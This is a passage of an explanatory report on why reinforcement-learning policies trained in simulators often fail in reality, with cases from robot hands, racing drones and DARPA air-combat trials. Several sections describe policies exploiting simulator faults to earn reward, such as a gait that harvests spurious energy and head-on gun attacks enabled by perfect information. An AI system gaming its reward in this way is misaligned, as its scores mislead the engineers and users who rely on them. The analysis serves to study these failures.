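The table compares the two limits for g = 0.99 and a maximum value of 100.

| Error per step (d) | Highest chance of divergence within 100 steps | Value error allowed by the simulation lemma | Value error allowed by Lobel and Parr |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 10% | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 0.01 | 63% | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.05 | 99% | 495 | 83.2 |

Even the tighter limit allows a 1 per cent error to halve a policy's value, as an example from Lobel and Parr shows. In one world, a machine earns a reward of 1 at every step forever. In the other, it has a 1 per cent chance at each step of entering a state where it earns nothing and cannot leave. The policy's value is 100 in the first world and about 50 in the second. A simulator that left out a similar risk, such as a small chance of losing the aircraft at each step, would overstate the policy's value by the same amount.

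These limits apply to a single policy run in both the simulator and the real world. Training also selects a policy, and the one that scores best in the simulator may fall short of the best real-world policy by up to twice the limit. This is because the simulator may score the best real-world policy too low and the selected policy too high.

### Why feedback often does better

Real systems usually do much better than these worst cases, which occur only when errors lead to a bad state that the system can't recover from. A truck that skids slightly, for example, can steer back.

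Total variation distance can also exaggerate small errors in physical movement. If a simulator always places a robot's hand exactly 1 millimetre to the left of its real position, the simulated and real positions never coincide, so d equals 1, its maximum, even though the error may not affect the task. For such problems, Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, often prefer measures that account for how far apart the predicted outcomes are.

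A simple model of drift shows how much feedback can help. Suppose that a simulator's error pushes a robot 1 millimetre off course at every step, and that the robot carries over a fraction *a* of its previous deviation:

next deviation = a × deviation + 1 mm

Suppose each step adds an error of 1 millimetre. If the policy observes its position and corrects a fifth of the deviation each time, *a* is 0.8 and the deviation never exceeds 5 millimetres. If it follows a memorised sequence of movements, *a* is 1 and the robot is 100 millimetres off course after 100 steps. If the system is unstable, so that any deviation grows by 5 per cent per step, *a* is 1.05 and the robot is 2.6 metres off course after the same number of steps.

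Feedback is why a simulator can be wrong in many details and still produce a useful policy. Aljalbout and colleagues consider an exact copy of reality neither achievable nor necessary, and they recommend faster control loops, which let a robot respond sooner when reality differs from the simulation. But feedback only works if observations are recent and roughly accurate, and if commands take effect when the policy expects. A late correction can increase a deviation that has changed direction since it was measured.

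### What delay and noise cost

*An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020) measured what happens when standard simulated tasks lose their convenient features. The four tasks were swinging a pole upright on a moving cart and walking with a two-legged, a four-legged and a humanoid body. Two leading learning algorithms of the time, D4PG and DMPO, trained on each task for 30,000 episodes.

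The researchers then combined several disturbances at three levels of difficulty. At the easy level, observations and actions each arrived three time steps late, and rewards ten. Observations and actions carried a little random noise, and sensors occasionally froze or dropped out for a single step. One physical property of the body, such as the length of the walker's thigh, varied slightly between episodes, and the program received ten extra, meaningless inputs. Each of these disturbances alone had left the algorithms close to their best performance. The table gives D4PG's average scores out of 1,000.

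| Task | No disturbance | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 860 | 482 | 175 | 108 |
| Two-legged walker | 983 | 514 | 75 | 60 |
| Four-legged walker | 999 | 788 | 268 | 281 |
| Humanoid | 934 | 103 | 1 | 1 |

Even with the easy combination, the two-legged walker lost almost half its score and the humanoid lost nearly nine-tenths. The humanoid's score under DMPO fell further, from 788 to about 1 at the easy level.

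The size of the problem does not explain this pattern. The four-legged walker receives more inputs than the humanoid, 78 against 67, but lost the least. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues had noticed that it also coped best when the program had to repeat each action for several steps, and they attributed this to its natural stability. A four-legged body tends to stay up between corrections, while a humanoid starts to fall. Of the individual disturbances, late observations and late actions reduced scores quickly. Late rewards did little harm on most tasks until the delay reached about 100 steps, since they affect how a program learns but not the information it has when it acts. Meaningless extra inputs mostly just slowed learning.

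These losses show how much harder the task becomes with disturbances, even for a program that can practise with them. They are not sim-to-real gaps in the sense of G, because the programs trained with the disturbances present. In a separate experiment, the researchers took D4PG policies trained without disturbances and changed the body or its surroundings, for example the length of a limb or the friction of the ground. This is closer to moving from a simulator to reality, and in many cases the policy failed completely.

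Later work has used delays measured on real equipment. Wikman, Proutiere and Broman (2025), in *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning for Unobservable Random Delays*, recorded 100,000 delays on a university library's WiFi network, and as many in an office, and replayed them in simulated walking and running tasks. They also added 5 per cent noise to the actions, because delay should in theory do no harm in a simulator without randomness. A program that knows its last observation and every action since can work out its current position, but noise makes that calculation unreliable.

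SAC, a widely used learning algorithm with no special provision for delay, scored 955 on the humanoid task with the library's delays, while the researchers' new method scored 5,606. On a two-legged walking task, SAC scored 514 and the new method scored 4,425. The new method prepares different actions for different possible arrival times, and a device on the robot picks the right one when the message arrives. Much of the performance that a standard algorithm loses to delay can therefore be recovered, at least when delays resemble earlier ones, as they did in these tests. The new method had a smaller advantage over other methods designed for delay. It still came first in 15 of 25 comparisons when the researchers varied the length of delay that those methods assumed.

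Noise and delay can do more damage together than either does alone. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning under Random Observation Delays* (2025) tested several methods on a simulated running task in which observations arrived up to ten steps late. One, DCAC, did well without noise but deteriorated sharply when the noise was strong. Chance is harmless in backgammon partly because the player sees each roll before moving, but it does much more harm when a system has to act before it can see the outcome of the latest chance event.

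Algorithms built to withstand disturbances have not solved the problem either. In *Robust Gymnasium*, Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025) assembled more than sixty tasks in which the observations, the actions or the environment itself can be disturbed. Standard algorithms and those designed for robustness both often performed poorly on difficult tasks, even when only one of the three was disturbed.

### Why optimisation widens the gap

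A policy can run into a simulator's errors by accident. Training makes the problem worse because it selects the policy with the highest simulated score, and that score may be high because of skill or because an error inflated it.

Suppose that 1,000 policies are all worth exactly 50 in reality, but the simulator's score for each is off by a random amount that follows a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5. The policy with the highest simulated score will then score about 66 on average, 16 points more than it is worth, even though the simulator has no overall bias. This gap grows as the search covers more policies, even if the simulator stays the same. It would average about 8 points with ten policies and about 24 with a million.

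Reinforcement learning also steers a program towards actions that earn reward, rather than just choosing from a list. Because the reward comes from the simulator, training strengthens an action that earns reward through a fault just as it would one that earns it through skill. If a simulated foot gains a little energy whenever it strikes the ground, a program rewarded for speed will tend to develop a gait with many small impacts. Those impacts would slow or damage a real robot.

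Developers usually judge a simulator by its average accuracy, which can hide an important error. Dann and colleagues point out that a simulator may be 99 per cent accurate on average and still be wrong about one crucial transition, which a policy can learn to visit repeatedly. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) contains a version of the simulation lemma that uses the average error over the situations the policy visits in the simulator, instead of the largest error anywhere. This average is small for a fixed policy that stays where the simulator is accurate. But training changes which situations the policy visits, and favours those where the simulator overestimates how well the policy will do. For the same reason, a simulator that is good enough to check a controller designed by people may not be good enough to train one, because the designers were not searching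 for the simulator's faults.

Only some errors attract a policy in this way. If a simulator has too much friction, a fast route looks worse than it is, and training steers the policy away from it. The policy then misses the faster route in reality, but G does not measure this loss, because the policy performs as well as the simulator predicted on the route it takes. Other errors have no effect. Dann and colleagues give the example of a television showing static in the background. A simulator that leaves out the static predicts the scene badly but still gives every policy its correct value. They therefore propose training a simulator against an opponent that searches for the policy whose simulated and real values differ most. In their experiments, this reduced prediction errors by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2 in the situations that matter most for the policy's value.

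The problem is worse when a program learns its simulator from data, because the simulator is least accurate where it has the least data. A common precaution, described by Lin and Sun, is to start from recorded real situations and simulate only a few steps ahead. If each step has a 1 per cent chance of error, the chance of divergence is at most 5 per cent after five steps, compared with 63 per cent after a hundred.

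### Equal scores, different behaviour

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training process underspecified when it can produce many models that score equally well on test data resembling the training data. Those models may behave very differently in use, and even a careful developer may have no basis for choosing among them, because their test scores don't show which model will behave in which way.

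An epidemic provides a simple example. In a standard model, each infected person passes the disease to β others a day and stays infectious for D days. Early in an outbreak, cases grow at the rate β − 1/D, and only that difference can be estimated from the case counts. A disease with β = 0.3 and D = 10 therefore looks the same at first as one with β = 1.2 and D = 1, since both grow at a rate of 0.2 a day. In the model, the first would have 30 per cent of the population infected at its peak, and the second about 1.5 per cent. The trained program's forecast depends on the values it happened to start from.

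The epidemic model is itself a simulator, and developers face the same difficulty when they tune other simulators to match recorded data. If a flight simulator sets both the aircraft's mass and its engine thrust 10 per cent too high, the simulated aircraft accelerates just like the real one, if we ignore air resistance. The errors no longer cancel once the aircraft takes on a heavy load. A perfect match with past flights is therefore weaker evidence of accuracy than it appears.

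Neural networks have millions of parameters, whose values must be learned from data. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 networks to recognise objects in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. The networks differed only in the random seed, the number that determines arbitrary details such as the starting parameters. On the standard test, their accuracy was nearly identical, averaging 75.9 per cent with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, average accuracy fell to 19.7 per cent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A network's accuracy on the standard test was of little use in predicting its accuracy on the pixelated photographs.

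A larger network, first trained on a much bigger collection of pictures, scored 86.2 per cent on the standard test and 55.5 per cent on the pixelated photographs. More training data greatly reduced the average drop in accuracy, but copies of this network still varied far more on altered photographs. The standard deviation of their scores was 1.9 points on low-contrast pictures, compared with about 0.1 on the standard test.

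The same thing happened with a network for diabetic retinopathy, the eye disease that the program in the Thai clinics detects. Ten copies of the network differed only in some of the random values at the start of their final stage of training. Their accuracy varied more on photographs from a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test. Two copies gave equally reliable probabilities for the four familiar camera types, but the reliability of their probabilities clearly differed for the new type.

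With underspecification, one of the models that training can produce may be good, but the usual test can't identify it. Developers can sometimes find it by testing under the conditions that matter, such as with the new camera. The weather model trained without strong tropical cyclones failed for a different reason, since nothing in its data could have taught it to forecast them.

The experiments by D'Amour and colleagues covered models that make predictions, not policies that choose actions. Policies are probably at least as vulnerable, since they use the same kind of network and a small difference in one action changes every situation that follows. If an air force retrained a policy and changed only the random seed, the new policy could score the same in the simulator but fly the aircraft differently in conditions that the simulator left out.

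## Can training methods close the gap between simulation and reality?

If developers know roughly where their simulator is wrong, they can often train a policy to tolerate its errors or correct for them. They can also measure the largest errors and remove them. This is the main argument for treating the sim-to-real gap as an engineering problem. Aljalbout and colleagues list four-legged robots that walk over difficult ground, arms that assemble parts and racing drones that beat human champions, all of which learned in simulation. Modern simulators run thousands of robots at once on graphics processors, so a policy can practise in many versions of the world.

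### Four ways to cope with an inexact simulator

Suppose a robot car drives at 20 metres per second towards a barrier. Its stopping distance is v² / (2μg), where v is its speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.8 m/s²) and μ is the coefficient of friction between tyres and road. If μ is 0.8 on a dry road, the car needs 25.5 metres to stop. If μ is 0.4 on a wet one, it needs 51 metres. If a policy trained only on a simulated dry road starts braking 25.5 metres from the barrier on a wet road, the car will hit the barrier at about 14 metres per second.

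Domain randomisation varies the simulator's settings during training so that the policy works across many possible worlds. Before each practice run, the program draws new settings, written ξ, from a range that the engineers chose. Training then maximises the average reward over all of them:

J_DR(π) = E over ξ of [ J(π, ξ) ]

Engineers don't need to know the real friction as long as it lies within the training range, but the policy becomes more cautious as a result. If the car can't sense friction and a crash is far worse than a slow arrival, the best policy for values between 0.4 and 0.8 starts braking 51 metres from the barrier on every road, twice as far away as a dry road requires. This training doesn't protect the car outside the range. On ice, where μ is 0.1, it would hit the barrier at about 17 metres per second. If the engineers added ice to the range, the car would start braking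 204 metres away in all weather. Very wide ranges can also make training unstable, as Da and colleagues warn, so some developers start with narrow ranges and widen them as the policy improves.

System identification fits the simulator to measurements. Engineers send the same commands to the real machine and the simulated one, record how both move, and look for the settings that make the difference smallest:

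ξ* = the ξ that minimises Σ | x_real(t) − x_sim(t, ξ) |²

Here x(t) is the machine's position at time t. One test stop would reveal the car's friction, and the policy could then brake at 26 metres. This method needs instruments and access to the real system. Several combinations of settings may fit equally well, as when errors in mass and thrust cancel out in a flight simulator. The fit also becomes outdated when rain changes the friction.

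With online adaptation, the policy estimates the settings while it acts. A car with this ability could brake lightly 250 metres from the barrier, measure how sharply it slows, and choose its braking point accordingly. Developers usually get this behaviour by combining domain randomisation with a network that has a memory. Because every practice run takes place in a slightly different world, a policy earns more reward if it uses its early observations to identify which world it is in. But the policy needs time for a safe test, and conditions have to stay the same afterwards, which they would not if the car tested its brakes on dry tarmac and then reached a patch of ice.

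Fine-tuning on real data means training an already trained policy further, using real experience. The policy can practise on the real machine, or engineers can use the machine's recordings to correct the simulator and resume training there. Either way, the policy needs much less real experience than one trained from scratch. Somebody still has to run the machine with an imperfect policy to collect the data, and the improvement may not extend beyond the place where they collected it.

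### A robot hand and a Rubik's Cube

*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) describes an OpenAI project that combined three of these methods. An ordinary program worked out which faces to turn, so the hard part was sensing the cube and manipulating it with five robotic fingers. The policy learned entirely in simulation. Over several months, it practiced for the equivalent of about 13,000 years on 64 graphics processors and 920 other machines with 32 processor cores each.

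The team used system identification to make the simulated hand behave more like the real one. When they sent the same commands to both hands, the fingers moved visibly differently. The inner part of the real hand's fingers bent before the tip, as in a human hand, whereas the simulated joints bent together. The team added tendons and pulleys to the simulation and fitted its settings to recordings of the real hand, which improved performance significantly. For the cube, whose 26 visible pieces rub, flex and snap into place in ways that are very hard to model, they relied instead on automatic domain randomisation. This algorithm starts with a single simulated world and widens the range of each setting as the policy improves.

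They compared this with ranges that people had chosen, on the easier task of turning a block to one target position after another. Each trial ended after 50 successes, or earlier if the hand dropped the block or ran out of time. The table gives averages over 500 simulated trials and ten real ones.

| Training | Successes in simulation | Successes on the real hand |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-chosen ranges | 42.5 | 2.7 |
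| Automatic ranges, same training time | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatic ranges, longer training on more computers | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The first two policies scored about the same in simulation, but one did five times as well as the other in reality. Hand-chosen ranges had worked better in an earlier project, when the team spent months tuning them to suit the equipment. The policy from that project averaged 18.8 successes on the real hand. When Akkaya and colleagues ran the same policy again, it averaged 4.0, presumably because they had since modified the hand and its surroundings.

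Randomisation mattered even more for vision. A network trained on simulated images without randomisation estimated the cube's orientation with an error of about 4 degrees in simulation but 129 degrees on real images. With randomised lighting, materials and other details, the error was 6.5 degrees in simulation and 7.8 degrees on real images.

For the full task, the team chose a scramble that takes 26 quarter-turns, the most that any cube can need, and 17 flips of the whole cube. The best policy completed it in two of ten trials and got at least halfway in six. In those trials, sensors built into the cube reported the angle of each face. When the policy had to judge those angles from cameras, it got halfway twice and never finished. Even a hand that completed each move with a probability of 96.3 per cent would get through all 43 only about 20 per cent of the time. Most scrambles need fewer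 turns, so the hand would do better on a typical cube.

The policy adapted during trials. In 10,000 simulated trials, it became faster with practice, and after many flips it needed about 4 seconds for each, 1.6 seconds less than for the first. Erasing its memory temporarily slowed it down again. When the researchers disabled a random joint partway through, failures jumped and then became less frequent, though the policy never fully made up for the loss. The real hand kept turning faces while wearing a rubber glove, with some of its fingers tied together, and while someone poked it with a toy giraffe, none of which had been part of training. The researchers did not measure how much these disturbances reduced performance. They noticed that the hand seemed more likely to drop the cube early in a trial, when the policy had little information about how that cube behaved, but a drop did little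 harm and the hand could start again.

### Fifty seconds of corrections

Two successes in ten is a long way from mastery. Drone racing provides stronger evidence, because policies trained in simulation have beaten the best human pilots at a real sport. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, describe Swift, a drone that races through a course of square gates using only the sensors and computer it carries. Its developers did not randomise the drone's physical properties during training. They corrected the simulator with real flight data, in five steps:

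1. The policy trained in simulation for 100 million steps, which took 50 minutes on one workstation.
2. The drone then flew the real course three times, for about 50 seconds in total, while a motion-capture system in the room measured its exact position.
3. The team compared those measurements with the drone's own estimates of its position and speed, and compared its real acceleration with the simulator's prediction.
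4. They built both kinds of error into the simulator. The sensing errors varied randomly from flight to flight, so a statistical model generated new, realistic ones for each practice run. The acceleration errors were mostly repeatable, so the simulator averaged the errors from the five most similar recorded moments.
5. The policy trained for another 20 million steps in the corrected simulator.

After that, Swift flew without motion capture. The project relied on more real measurements than those from the 50 seconds, because the team had also used flight data to fit the simulator's models of air resistance and the battery.

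Swift raced three human champions, who had a week to practise on the course, and won 15 of 25 races. Its fastest time beat the best human time by half a second. It reacted in 40 milliseconds, compared with an average of 220 for expert pilots, and it could measure its own acceleration, which a pilot wearing a video headset cannot feel. But the pilots' cameras refreshed four times as often as Swift's. Of Swift's ten defeats, four followed a collision with the other drone, four followed a collision with a gate, and two happened because it was slower.

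The team also tested in simulation how much the corrections helped, comparing Swift with three alternatives: a policy trained in an idealised simulator, a version of it with domain randomisation, and a conventional controller that follows a precomputed path. All of them completed the course under ideal conditions. With realistic aerodynamics or realistic sensing errors, none of the alternatives finished a lap, while Swift slowed only slightly. Kaufmann and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not entirely fair, since only Swift had learned from real data. When they gave the alternatives the same model of sensing errors, all three improved, but Swift was still the only one to complete the course reliably.

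Those corrections were specific to one drone on one course. Swift's vision system relies on the surroundings looking as they did in training, and it can fail if, for example, the lighting changes, which human pilots handle well. Human pilots can also crash at full speed and carry on if the drone still works, but Swift was never trained to recover from a crash. Its developers suggest collecting data under more varied conditions. That should help with lighting, but each added condition would require more flights.

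### Racing on somebody else's course

Swift's developers had chosen the drone, the room and the conditions. Teams at a championship in Abu Dhabi in April 2025 did not have that control. The organisers built the drones and the course, allowed no motion capture and did not let teams measure the course precisely. Each drone had one forward-facing camera. A drone from Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands won, and the university described it as the first drone to beat human pilots in an international competition.

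*MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes a racing drone controlled by a small neural network, with three layers of 64 units, that sent commands directly to the motors 500 times a second. When training most of its networks, the team varied nearly every physical property of the simulated drone by 40 to 50 per cent. During the fastest lap, the real forces on the drone sometimes differed from the standard model by more than 30 per cent, but the drone stayed stable and finished.

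Randomisation could not solve every problem. The camera sat on a flexible mount and pointed in a slightly different direction after each crash or repair, so the drone would misjudge where it was. The team estimated the new camera angle by system identification, using only the drone's own recordings and the known size, shape and position of every gate. After a repair, they flew the course with one of their more cautious networks, then searched for the angle at which the gates' predicted outlines best matched the recorded images.

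The drone completed two laps of the eleven-gate course in 16.56 seconds, reached 100 kilometres per hour, and then beat three former world champions in a knockout contest. It finished its first two heats in 17.18 and 16.59 seconds, and neither opponent recorded a time. The final was less conclusive than the title suggests, since the results give no finishing time for either the drone or its opponent. Other teams with the same hardware did much worse in the main time trial. *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025), by another team that reached the podium, reports a top speed of 43.2 kilometres per hour in that trial. Success therefore depended heavily on how well each team used these methods.

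In the Delft team's comparison of simulated and real flights, simulation predicted lap times well but was a worse guide to crashes, because the simulator did not accurately reproduce the drone's errors in estimating its position from camera images. The team's most reliable network completed 38 of 43 real flights, or 88.4 per cent, and most of the failures came from hardware or development problems. That is good enough for a racing team that can repair its drone and try again. If each flight independently had that chance of success, ten flights in a row would succeed only about 29 per cent of the time.

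The defence writers Bunker and Bunker (2026), in *AI Racing Drone Beats Human Controlled FPV Racing Drones on Aerial Racetrack*, called the Delft drone's victory an overlooked "AlphaGo moment" with implications for future war. In one way the comparison understates the drone's achievement, since AlphaGo trained on an exact copy of its game and the drone did not. But the drone had a map of every gate, and in the knockout race it faced only one opponent, who was trying to finish first, not bring it down. In a separate race between four autonomous drones flying at once, the Delft drone came third because it had no way to avoid collisions.

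Humans won the rematch in January 2026, when Minchan Kim, a world champion pilot, beat a drone from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute by five heats to four. According to DroneDJ, the drone clipped a gate in the deciding heat and failed to recover. Bernama, the Malaysian news agency, reports that the same team had set the championship's fastest autonomous lap, at 12.032 seconds, with Delft second at 12.832. A single heat can't settle who flies better, but it is telling that a very fast drone lost as Swift often had, by hitting something.

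### Detailed simulators or crude ones?

Swift's success came from a more accurate simulator, and the Delft team's largely from a more varied one. Researchers disagree about which approach deserves the effort. In October 2023 DARPA (2023) invited proposals for a programme called TIAMAT, short for Transfer from Imprecise and Abstract Models to Autonomous Technologies. Its premise is that a policy will transfer faster if it learns from many crude simulators than from one detailed one. The programme's manager, Alvaro Velasquez, told Army Technology that an agent trained entirely in high fidelity "overfits to the dynamics of the simulation". Overfitting means learning the peculiarities of the training material instead of the general pattern, like a student who memorises the answers to last year's exam.

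Noorani, Serlin and colleagues (2025) explain in *From Abstraction to Reality* that the programme's designers expect diverse simulators to make robots flexible, as very diverse text did for large language models. The simulators can look completely different as long as they share some underlying meaning. For example, doors come in many designs but all let people through, and a robot that has learned this in several crude simulators may be able to use an unfamiliar door. The designers also want faster training, because the US Air Force plans its operations in a 24-hour cycle and training in a detailed simulator can take months. The proposal combines many crude simulators with a limited amount of detailed simulation.

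In *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* (2026), Dantas, Maximo and Yoneyama take the opposite view, that an agent keeps more of its skill outside the simulator if the simulator reproduces real aircraft, sensors and weapons more exactly. The simulation lemma partly supports this, since a smaller error per step lowers the limit on how wrong a policy's predicted value can be. But their agents have run only in simulation, so their results cannot test the claim.

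One experiment shows that extra variety can do harm. Researchers trained networks to imitate a pilot's control movements from 30 recorded flights in a simulator, then added artificial flights produced by another network. When the networks had full information about the aircraft's motion, every batch of artificial flights made them worse. Adding 150 of these flights reduced the share of variation in the pilot's commands that the simplest network could explain from 73 to 40 per cent. The artificial flights helped that network only when it lacked some of the measurements. This was a small test of imitation, not of reinforcement learning in crude simulators, but it suggests that variety is useful mainly where accurate information is missing.

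There is still little direct evidence for DARPA's position. Noorani and colleagues cite a 2023 study of robot navigation by Joanne Truong and others, which found that lower-fidelity simulation led to better transfer. Navigation may suit crude simulators particularly well, since choosing a route through a building depends little on the exact forces in a robot's legs. TIAMAT was to test the idea in two phases of 18 months each. In the first, 14 teams would transfer policies from basic simulators to unfamiliar simulated places, with an hour to explore. In the second, a four-legged robot would carry out tasks at an undisclosed real location. Noorani and colleagues describe these plans but report no results, and DARPA's web page for the programme, *Transfer from Imprecise and Abstract Models to Autonomous Technologies*, still presents the idea as a theory to test.

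Even a good result may be hard to interpret, because the teams are scheduled to practice for eight hours on the real terrain before the final challenge. A high score could come from training in the crude simulators, from the practice or from both. A fair test would include a policy trained in a detailed simulator and give it the same eight hours of practice.

Robots that have already moved from simulation to reality suggest that the two sides disagree less than they appear to. OpenAI's team modelled the hand more accurately and randomised the cube. The Delft team randomised the drone's physical properties and measured the camera's angle. In both projects, engineers measured what was easy to measure and randomised properties that were harder to measure. Swift shows that accurate modelling can help a great deal at the limits of performance, and the Delft results are consistent with this. The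 Delft team's fastest network trained with narrower ranges for several settings than its safest one, but it also had different rewards and more training, so the ranges may not explain its speed.

### What the successes have in common

Engineers understood most of the physics in these tasks before any training began. The equations for a drone with four propellers are well established, so engineers only had to measure or vary the remaining quantities. The Rubik's Cube was harder to model, and the robot hand that manipulated it was much less reliable than the drones.

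The machines could also measure the quantities their tasks depended on. A drone that sees a gate of known size at a known place can calculate its own position, and the hand did far better with sensors inside the cube than with cameras alone. The tasks were also short. A winning run in Abu Dhabi lasted about 17 seconds, which leaves little time for errors to build up or conditions to change. Every team could fail safely, so when they crashed drones or dropped cubes, they found out why and tried again with the same equipment on the same course.

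These results count against the broad claim that skills learned in a virtual environment transfer poorly to the real world. Racing drones face turbulent air, blurred images and saturated sensors, at speeds where a tenth of a second matters, yet they beat people with years of practice. The difference between games and reality is therefore not enough on its own to show that a system's skills will transfer poorly.

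A narrower version of the claim fits the evidence better. Games also have known rules, quick feedback, repeatable trials and a clear score, and the successful robots kept much of each advantage. Where one was missing, performance often suffered, as when Swift met another drone in its path or the hand had to judge the cube's faces by sight. This pattern is a reason to expect trouble in a task that lacks several of these advantages at once, though it isn't proof, because researchers choose tasks they expect to solve and seldom publish their failures.

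DARPA's programme page says that military systems, unlike warehouse robots, will face varying lighting, flight dynamics that may differ from the model, and adversaries that nobody can model exactly. Training methods can help a good deal with the first two, because engineers can vary the lighting in a simulator and measure how an aircraft handles. They have no comparable way to measure what an opponent will do. Aljalbout and colleagues note that simulators usually represent people as simple agents with preset movements, and that a policy may learn to exploit those simplifications. For a fighter aircraft, flying skill should therefore transfer to reality more easily than the ability to predict the enemy pilot.

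## What happened when air-combat AI left the simulator?

Air combat is a good place to check whether flying skill transfers from simulation to reality, because the US military has taken one line of work from a simulated contest to real fighters. DARPA began its Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme in 2019 to automate dogfights, in which fighters manoeuvre within sight of each other, and to build pilots' trust in the automation. It started with the AlphaDogfight Trials, which took place entirely in simulation and ended in August 2020. AI was flying a real F-16 by December 2022, but it did not use a sensor on that aircraft to pursue a live target until April 2026.

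### Five wins in a simulator

The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) built the simulator and ran the contest. Eight teams, from a four-person firm to large defence contractors, had less than a year to produce a program that could fly an F-16 in one-on-one combat. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) says reinforcement learning suited the task because the simulation ran much faster than real time and its fixed rules were easy to turn into a reward.

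In the final, a program from Heron Systems, a small company in Maryland, beat Lockheed Martin's by 16 kills to 4. Heron's program then won all five simulated dogfights against an experienced F-16 pilot with the call sign Banger. It scored quick kills at the "merge", when two approaching aircraft meet, with very accurate gun attacks from the front. Banger survived the early merges only in the fifth fight, by manoeuvring hard to prolong it.

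*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2023) reports that Lockheed's program also beat a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course 5–0. If human and machine were equally good, the human would lose five fights in a row only about 3 per cent of the time (0.5^5 ≈ 0.03). Two such results leave little doubt that the programs were better at this contest.

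The flight model was fairly realistic. It came from JSBSim, open-source software that calculates how an F-16 moves in three directions and rotates about three axes. The AI program set the stick, rudder and throttle, which are a pilot's main controls, 50 times per simulated second.

The program's information about its opponent was much less realistic. The simulator supplied the other aircraft's exact position, velocity, orientation and rate of rotation, with no sensor noise. It also supplied the opponent's "health", meaning how much more damage it could take, which a real pilot has no way to look up. APL designed the human pilot's virtual-reality display to give matching information, but a person cannot use exact numbers fifty times a second.

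The gun was simpler still. An aircraft damaged its opponent whenever the opponent was inside a cone 2 degrees wide that extended from its nose, at a distance *d* of between 500 and 3,000 feet:

damage per second = (3,000 − d) / 2,500

In the simulator, a target 500 feet away took damage two and a half times as fast as one 2,000 feet away. The simulator fired no shells, so the program only had to point its aircraft's nose at the opponent. A real pilot has to aim ahead of a turning target, because a shell takes about a second to travel 3,000 feet. The first aircraft to lose all its health or drop below an altitude of 1,000 feet lost the fight, and a fight that lasted 300 seconds was a draw.

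These rules help explain the head-on attacks. Lockheed's program had three policies for flying and a fourth that chose among them ten times a second. One of the three earned reward for getting behind its opponent, as fighter pilots learn to do. The other two earned reward for pointing at the opponent from any direction, so they learned to attack from all sides, including head on. Banger instead used tactics similar to those for a real F-16.

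Sandboxx's *AI wins flawless victory against human fighter pilot in DARPA dogfight* reports that pilots who watched the contest said such attacks would break the training rules for a real practice dogfight. This objection is only partly convincing, because those rules exist to keep colleagues from colliding and would not apply in a war. An air force might also accept a risk of collision for a pilotless aircraft that it would never accept for a crewed one. The attacks' dependence on exact knowledge of the opponent's position is a more serious problem. The cone extended 1 degree to either side of the nose, so if the program's information had been wrong by more than 1 degree, or about 35 feet at a distance of 2,000 feet, a perfectly flown attack would have missed.

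DARPA and APL acknowledged these limits. In DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020), the programme manager, Colonel Dan Javorsek, said the AI had consistently beaten a human "in this limited environment". DeMay and colleagues list perfect information among the contest's unrealistic features.

Lockheed's team also found that running the same program on a different type of graphics processor turned some wins in simulated dogfights into losses and some losses into wins. The program's outputs changed by only about one part in a million, probably because the two processors rounded numbers differently, but these differences built up over the 15,000 decisions in a full-length fight. The team solved the problem by cutting the program's inputs to six decimal places and its outputs to two.

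A real aircraft will never match a simulator to six decimal places, but small differences may hardly change how many fights the program wins if they turn some wins into losses and some losses into wins. They do make any single fight hard to predict. A bias that always favours one side, such as always giving the program its opponent's exact position, is more likely to inflate the score.

### A real aircraft and an imaginary enemy

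DARPA had planned to test on small drones between simulation and full-size aircraft, but it skipped the drones and used the X-62A VISTA, a heavily modified two-seat F-16 that can imitate the handling of other aircraft. In December 2022, teams from EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and APL flew their programs on it over several days. EpiSci and PhysicsAI had competed in AlphaDogfight.

The opponents and weapons in these flights were still simulated, and a safety pilot was on board. The aircraft was the main thing that had changed, so the flights were a fairly clean test of flying skill. According to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who by then managed ACE, reported no major issues but "some differences compared to simulation-based results", which he said were to be expected. DARPA's account does not describe these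 differences or give their size.

The F-16's control system probably helped the AI a great deal. Designers gave up some of the aircraft's natural stability to make it more agile, so without a computer's help it does not return to steady flight after a disturbance. *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (Search, 2025) explains that a pilot's stick movements are more like requests, which the flight control system turns into movements of the control surfaces. The AI's requests went through the same system. Search, a military test pilot, doubts that a learned policy could succeed by moving the surfaces directly.

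The engineers had therefore used conventional software for the part of the job that was fastest and left the least room for error. This was sensible because delay had badly affected unstable bodies in simulated tests, but it means we cannot tell from these flights whether a learned policy could have stabilised the aircraft by itself.

### Against a human pilot

In September 2023, the X-62A flew against a human-piloted F-16. The Test Pilot School started with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to offensive ones, and finished with nose-to-nose engagements. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, according to *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024). If that was their combined speed, they would have closed the remaining distance in just over a second.

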